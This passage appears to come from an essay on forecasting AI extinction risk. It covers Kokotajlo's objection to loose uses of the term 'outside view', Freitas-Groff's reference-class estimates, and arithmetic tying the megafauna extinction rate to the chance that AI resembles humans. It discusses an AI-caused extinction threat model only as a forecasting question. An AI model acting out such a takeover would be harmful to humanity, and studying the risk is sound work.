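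Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects instead to how people use the term "outside view". He thinks it now covers too many methods, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The evidence that the outside view works comes mostly from reference classes with good data, but the other methods benefit from its reputation too. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method.

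The table shows why this would help. Projecting time horizons means extending a trend, and the nuclear comparison is mostly an analogy with a single case. Neither is much like counting how often feared inventions led to extinction, so evidence that one of these methods works gives little reason to trust the others.

Freitas-Groff answers the charge of reference class tennis by treating the classes as the start of a discussion. He thinks some will seem more plausible than others, even when there are many to choose from. The spread of results also shows which comparisons someone has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. In his results, the estimated risk rises with the weight a forecaster gives to humans' effect on other animals.

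The megafauna's 50 percent extinction rate makes this reply more precise. At that rate, a risk of 1 in 6 requires a 1 in 3 chance that AI resembles humans in the relevant way, while a risk of 1 in 10,000 requires a chance of only 1 in 5,000. Two forecasters at opposite ends of Freitas-Groff's range could then argue about how likely that resemblance is, which researchers can investigate by studying the goals and capabilities of AI systems.
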